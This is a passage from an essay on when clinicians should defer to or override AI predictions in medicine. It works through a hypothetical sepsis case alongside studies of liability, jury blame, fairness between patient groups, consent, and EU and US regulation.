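The argument can be extended to removing the doctor altogether. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who try to correct it will probably make care worse. In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel imagines an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, so it makes one mistake in 1,000 cases. A doctor who catches that mistake but wrongly overrules 1% of the correct answers adds about ten new ones.

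Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the essay's evidence, including the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which also found that combining people with AI lowered performance when the AI alone was better and raised it when the people alone were better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. The essay also cites research on people's tendency to distrust and override algorithms, which seems strongest among highly trained experts.

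Most of the evidence for AI's superiority comes from simulated cases, as the essay concedes. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven" in real medicine. Two of the four authors also have money at stake. Vinod Khosla invested early in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs a virtual primary care company.

The argument applies to Tom's case only if the AI has the information about the tablets, but an AI that interviews patients could have asked him about medicines. In one study the essay cites, doctors rated 97% of an AI system's interviews favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% of the physicians' interviews. But people may tell a machine less. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes an experiment in which people who believed they were writing to an AI described the symptoms of a fictional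 medical problem less well than people who believed they were writing to a doctor. If patients hold back like this, a doctor who talks to them will keep some of her advantage even over a very accurate model.

#### Neither deferring nor overruling

Pozzi and colleagues criticise all of these positions for assuming that one side of a disagreement must prevail. They imagine a 75-year-old patient who has a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, who has seen that the patient is stable and heard his worries about bleeding, prefers to withhold the drug and monitor him closely. On reflection, she might choose a short course of treatment, taking the system's recommendation into account without fully adopting it.

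The disagreement about Tom also has a middle way, which is to wait for his lactate result. Suppose it is due within the hour, and that in patients like him a raised lactate has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a normal one 0.25. The doctor's estimate of 20% will then become either 50% or 6%, both well clear of the threshold. The international guideline allows time for this when a patient isn't in shock. If the doctor is wrong about the tablets, a raised lactate would lead her to treat Tom an hour late instead of many hours late.

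This approach handles Tom's case best, but it offers less guidance than the alternatives. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for disagreements because the sources of disagreement vary too much, though a tired doctor on a night shift may need one.

### Responsibility without control

These arguments all assume that the doctor has time to think. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in the BMJ, questions that assumption. In its example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she must document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she risks liability if the tool proves right. The paper calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors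 of complex systems. It argues that relying on clinicians as the safeguard shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

A *Lancet* viewpoint, quoted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), similarly claims that human review often becomes "cursory approvals" under time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints.

In the version where Tom has only a virus, this critique highlights that the doctor was lucky to have a spare minute to ask about his medicines. On a busier night she might have accepted the alert, and the record would have shown that a clinician had reviewed it. In the version where Tom has sepsis, an inquiry would find her name on the override and might pay less attention to the hospital's decision to buy a model with no field for steroids, or to leave one doctor in charge of the department.

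The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but the autopilot had suddenly handed them control in a confusing situation, and years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand.

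A clinician who is blamed is in a moral crumple zone only when the blame is out of proportion to the control she had. Criticism of Tom's doctor would be fair if she had a quiet night and his bag was beside the bed, because she could have prevented the error. But if she had 12 other patients and the software did not show what the alert was based on, much of the responsibility belongs to those who arranged her work.

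*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a Shenzhen hospital's written policy on who is liable when care involving AI causes harm. Under the policy, developers are liable for harm from a proven design flaw, insufficient training data or a known error they failed to fix. A clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any harm that results. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, liability is divided after a review.

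Under that policy, Tom's doctor would have a strong incentive to follow the alert. If she overrides it, there is a 20% chance that he has sepsis and she alone is liable. If she follows it and he turns out not to need antibiotics, the harm is usually small, and the developer and hospital may share the liability. As written, the policy bases liability on whether the AI was correct, not on whether she had good reason to doubt it.

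According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision and treat the AI as a tool. But as accurate tools become part of normal care, courts could find doctors negligent for ignoring them.

### Experiments on blame

In a March 2026 experiment by Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall universities, 282 mock jurors judged an invented case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after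 the AI's result. If the groups were equal in size, the difference of 22 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points.

The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both scenarios, so the extra reading reduced blame without helping the patient. In the experiments on automation bias, judging first did not reliably make clinicians more accurate. A hospital might therefore adopt this practice because it protects staff in court, although it takes time and may do little for patients.

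Earlier work by the same group suggests that disagreeing with AI can itself count against a doctor. In a 2025 study, more than 1,300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes the lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, as saying that missing something could be legally worse for a radiologist if an AI found it than if no AI was used. The jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the problem, and when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Grayson Baird, who worked on the 2026 experiment, warns that such attitudes encourage radiologists not to disagree with AI, which leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

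Tom's doctor faces the same pressure. If he has sepsis, a jury will hear that the screen showed a 60% chance of sepsis and she did nothing. The jury should also hear that, if the model is well calibrated, 40 of every 100 patients with that prediction do not have sepsis.

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports another set of experiments, on how much people blame a hospital for a harmful error. The first tested three versions of an error on 299 people, nearly all British. Participants blamed the hospital most when AI had acted alone (an average rating of 5.8), less when a doctor and AI had worked together (5.1) and least when only a doctor was involved (4.7).

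A second experiment, with 602 people, distinguished three ways for doctors and AI to work together. Higher ratings mean more responsibility or a greater likelihood of suing.

| Who made the decision | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| AI first, then a doctor's review | 5.4 | 4.3 |
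| Doctor who combines AI advice with her own assessment | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Doctor alone | 4.8 | 3.7 |

People held the hospital less responsible when a doctor was closely involved, but not when oversight was limited. The effect of close involvement on legal action could be due to chance. Cambridge Judge Business School concludes that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That would be reasonable if the doctor makes her own assessment. If she has no time to, the hospital would be using her to reduce its own blame, which is close to what Elish describes. The ratings covered only the hospital, so they can't establish whether the blame moved to the doctor.

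People may also blame the AI. *Perceived responsibility in AI‑supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,653 people in Germany and compared doctors helped by an AI with doctors helped by a human colleague. Respondents tended to assign some moral responsibility to the AI. This is awkward for patients, because an AI can't apologise or pay compensation.

All of these studies used short written cases in which someone had already been harmed, whereas real jurors hear both sides and discuss the case with one another. The studies also leave out overrides that spared the patient a needless treatment, which don't lead to lawsuits.

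### When overrides make care more or less fair

An override can correct a model's bias or introduce the clinician's own. Suppose a model catches a share m of the sepsis cases in some group of patients, and clinicians notice a share r of the cases it misses. Together they catch

m + (1 − m) × r

The table applies this to a hypothetical model that works less well for one group of patients, perhaps because hospitals ran fewer tests on them.

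| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| Clinicians notice half of the missed cases in both groups | 90% | 82.5% | 7.5 |
| Clinicians notice half in Group 1 and a fifth in Group 2 | 90% | 72% | 18 |

The gap halves when clinicians are equally attentive to both groups, but it widens when they notice less in Group 2, even if they mean well and every override they make is right. Mottling, for example, is harder to see on dark skin, so a clinician who relies on it to override low predictions, as Ruth's did, will rescue more patients with light skin. Overrides that depend on what patients say can have the same effect, because not every patient shares a language with their doctor, as Tom did when he explained about his tablets.

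The last row also presents an ethical difficulty. Clinicians' overrides raise the share of sepsis caught in Group 2 from 65% to 72%, but they also widen the gap between Group 2 and Group 1. Banning overrides would narrow that gap but leave more patients in both groups untreated. It makes more sense to keep the overrides and raise Group 2's detection rate further, for instance by providing interpreters and teaching staff to look for signs that don't depend on skin colour.

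A clinician might instead try to correct the bias herself by raising the prediction for every patient in Group 2. This helps if she has the size of the bias right. But another clinician on the same ward may add nothing or twice as much, so a patient's treatment would depend on who was on duty. It is better for the hospital to make an adjustment for a whole group, because it can estimate the adjustment from data and check the result.

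A hospital also has to do the checking because each clinician sees only individual patients and so cannot see a gap of this kind at the bedside. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns the monitoring of fairness between groups to a separate layer of oversight that uses data from days or weeks of decisions.

Accuracy figures for each group may not be enough either. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out that a model can accurately reproduce existing inequalities in diagnosis and access to care. If doctors have long failed to diagnose a disease in some group, a model that predicts their diagnoses will look accurate while it repeats the failure. They therefore recommend comparing the patient outcomes that result from a hospital's entire use of the model.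 They cite Elish's study of Sepsis Watch, another alert system, whose success depended heavily on nurses who urged care teams to respond. If nurses on one ward have less time for this, the same model can lead to less fair care there. In the simulation of hidden predictions, fairness also depended partly on whether the model or the clinicians were more accurate.

### What patients should know

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* finds no reason to relax the ordinary rules of informed consent when AI contributes to a recommendation. The doctor still has to give her reasons, which is harder when some of them come from an opaque model.

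Tom's doctor could explain her decision to him in less than a minute. She would tell him that a program that reads his results has flagged sepsis as likely, but that she thinks his steroids explain the blood count, so she would rather watch him than start antibiotics at once. She would add that she will look again when the next result arrives, and that he should call her if he feels worse. Explaining this also makes the override safer, because once Tom hears that the decision depends on his taking steroids, he has a reason to mention that he isn't certain what his tablets are.

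Knowing that AI is used in their care gives patients little power on its own. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should also be able to question a recommendation and have a person review it, and that a right to refuse AI means little without a reasonable alternative. A patient can ask for a human radiologist, but a sepsis model is harder to refuse because it usually runs in the background on every record. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that patients should be able to find out who remains accountable for a decision and obtain a remedy if it causes avoidable harm.

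Disputes over AI-assisted decisions may also reach the courts. In China, about 14% of medical disputes involve a failure to inform the patient, according to *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*. If an AI-assisted decision leads to such a dispute, current Chinese law doesn't clearly divide the liability among the clinician, the hospital and the developer.

If people describe their symptoms less well to an AI, telling patients that software will process their answers might also lead them to say less, even when a doctor reads the answers too. The experiment compared an AI with a doctor and did not test the two together. A doctor can reduce the risk by telling patients that she will read their answers and make the decision.

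### Patients' values and built-in values

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in 2019 that choosing how a system ranks treatments involves a judgement about what matters. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by measures of survival. Some patients would accept a shorter life in return for fewer side effects. If the system presents its top-ranked treatment as the best, those patients may never learn that they had a choice. She saw this as a new form of paternalism, with the computer in place of the doctor, and called for systems that can adapt their rankings to each patient's values.

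Her argument is weaker for a model that gives only a probability, because whether Tom has sepsis does not depend on what he wants. But the alert also depends on the hospital's 25% threshold, which is based on the benefit of antibiotics being three times their harm. Suppose Tom once spent a month in hospital with a severe bowel infection brought on by antibiotics, and regards the harm as twice what the hospital assumes. By the earlier formula, his threshold is 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. He would still want antibiotics if his probability of sepsis were 60%, but at 30% the alert would recommend a treatment that he has good reason to decline.

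A doctor who sees only the word "treat" can't have this conversation, because she doesn't know whether the probability is 30% or 60%. A system that shows the probability separately from the recommendation lets her change the threshold for Tom without changing the prediction.

Developers also make a value judgement when they choose what to predict. For example, a model that predicts death does not estimate whether the patient will walk again.

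A doctor's recommendation can differ from a model's even when both favor caution. In Pozzi and colleagues' lung clot example, the system recommends blood thinners to avoid a dangerous clot, while the doctor prefers to withhold them to avoid dangerous bleeding. Only the patient can say which danger he fears more, and his answer might change if he knew that the two recommendations differed.

### European and American rules

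The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including most AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. Under Article 26(2), hospitals that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

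Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to AI in such medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028. Under either date, the duties do not yet bind hospitals that use these devices.

Existing European medical device law does little to fill the gap in the meantime. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes that this law calls for safety mechanisms, which could imply a way to override, but defines no duty of oversight. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends that hospitals adopt structured procedures for overrides and train staff not to dismiss AI reflexively or accept it blindly.

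Under a 2016 American law, the FDA does not regulate decision-support software as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use medical information about a patient or from other sources, such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its current, non-binding guidance, revised in January 2026.

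The software that read Ruth's X-ray does not meet the condition on images, so it counts as a device. The sepsis system that the FDA cleared in April 2026 also went through device regulation.

The two approaches leave different gaps, and neither would have settled what Tom's doctor should do about the tablets. The American conditions encourage developers to show clinicians the basis for a recommendation, but they don't require hospitals to give anyone time to read it. The European duty does apply to hospitals, but Pozzi and colleagues find the rules on overriding too vague for a clinician to know when she should do it.

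### When a right to override is not enough

Suppose a doctor receives 24 alerts in a shift and needs five minutes to check each one properly, or two hours in all. If she has only 40 minutes, she can check eight. She has the right to override all 24, but she can properly oversee only a third of them. If the hospital records every alert she closed as "reviewed by a clinician", it reports three times as much oversight as took place.

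Time pressure favors accepting the AI's output over overriding it. In the thyroid example, accepting the output took no explanation, while overriding it required documents and a difficult conversation. If accepting an alert takes one minute and overriding it takes ten, a busy doctor will accept more alerts, whatever she thinks of them. A hospital could reduce this effect by asking for the same one-line reason in both cases, which would also meet part of Jongsma and Sand's demand that clinicians justify agreeing with the AI.

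Doctors need information as much as they need time. Tom's doctor could reject the 60% because she knew that the white cell count had produced it. If the screen had shown only the number, she would have known about the steroids but not whether they undermined the prediction. Doctors need to know what the model used, what it lacked and how often it is wrong, but they don't need to become programmers. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* finds that obliging physicians to keep training in digital literacy adds to their workload and creates a false sense of security, since they remain non-specialists.

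A junior doctor has little practical authority to override a prediction, even where policy grants it, if she expects a reprimand for every missed case or if the rules make her solely liable. She also needs an effective way to intervene. If the software has no field for steroids, the next doctor to open Tom's record will see the 60% prediction again.

Duke Health summarises these four conditions and adds that hospitals should build them in from a system's purchase until its retirement. Gaube and colleagues warn that without such support, oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do it. Clinicians may also lose the skill that oversight requires if they seldom work without AI.

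Some oversight work should be done by people other than the treating clinician. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that regulators and hospitals can each do part of the governing, but much of it still falls to the clinician. Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight into layers, in which a radiologist might correct a single report, developers watch for declining accuracy, and a compliance officer can order a model to be retrained. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* similarly separates legal liability, the treating clinician's duties, the hospital's duties and the vendor's duties, and finds all four poorly specified.

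Dividing the duties this way would change how an inquiry judged Tom's case. The doctor would answer for whether she checked the tablets, the vendor for a model that doesn't account for a common drug, and the hospital for buying the model and for how many patients the doctor had that night. If a hospital can't give its clinicians the time and information to oversee a model, it should not name them as the safeguard. It can use the model for fewer decisions, pay for more staff, or accept responsibility for the model's errors.
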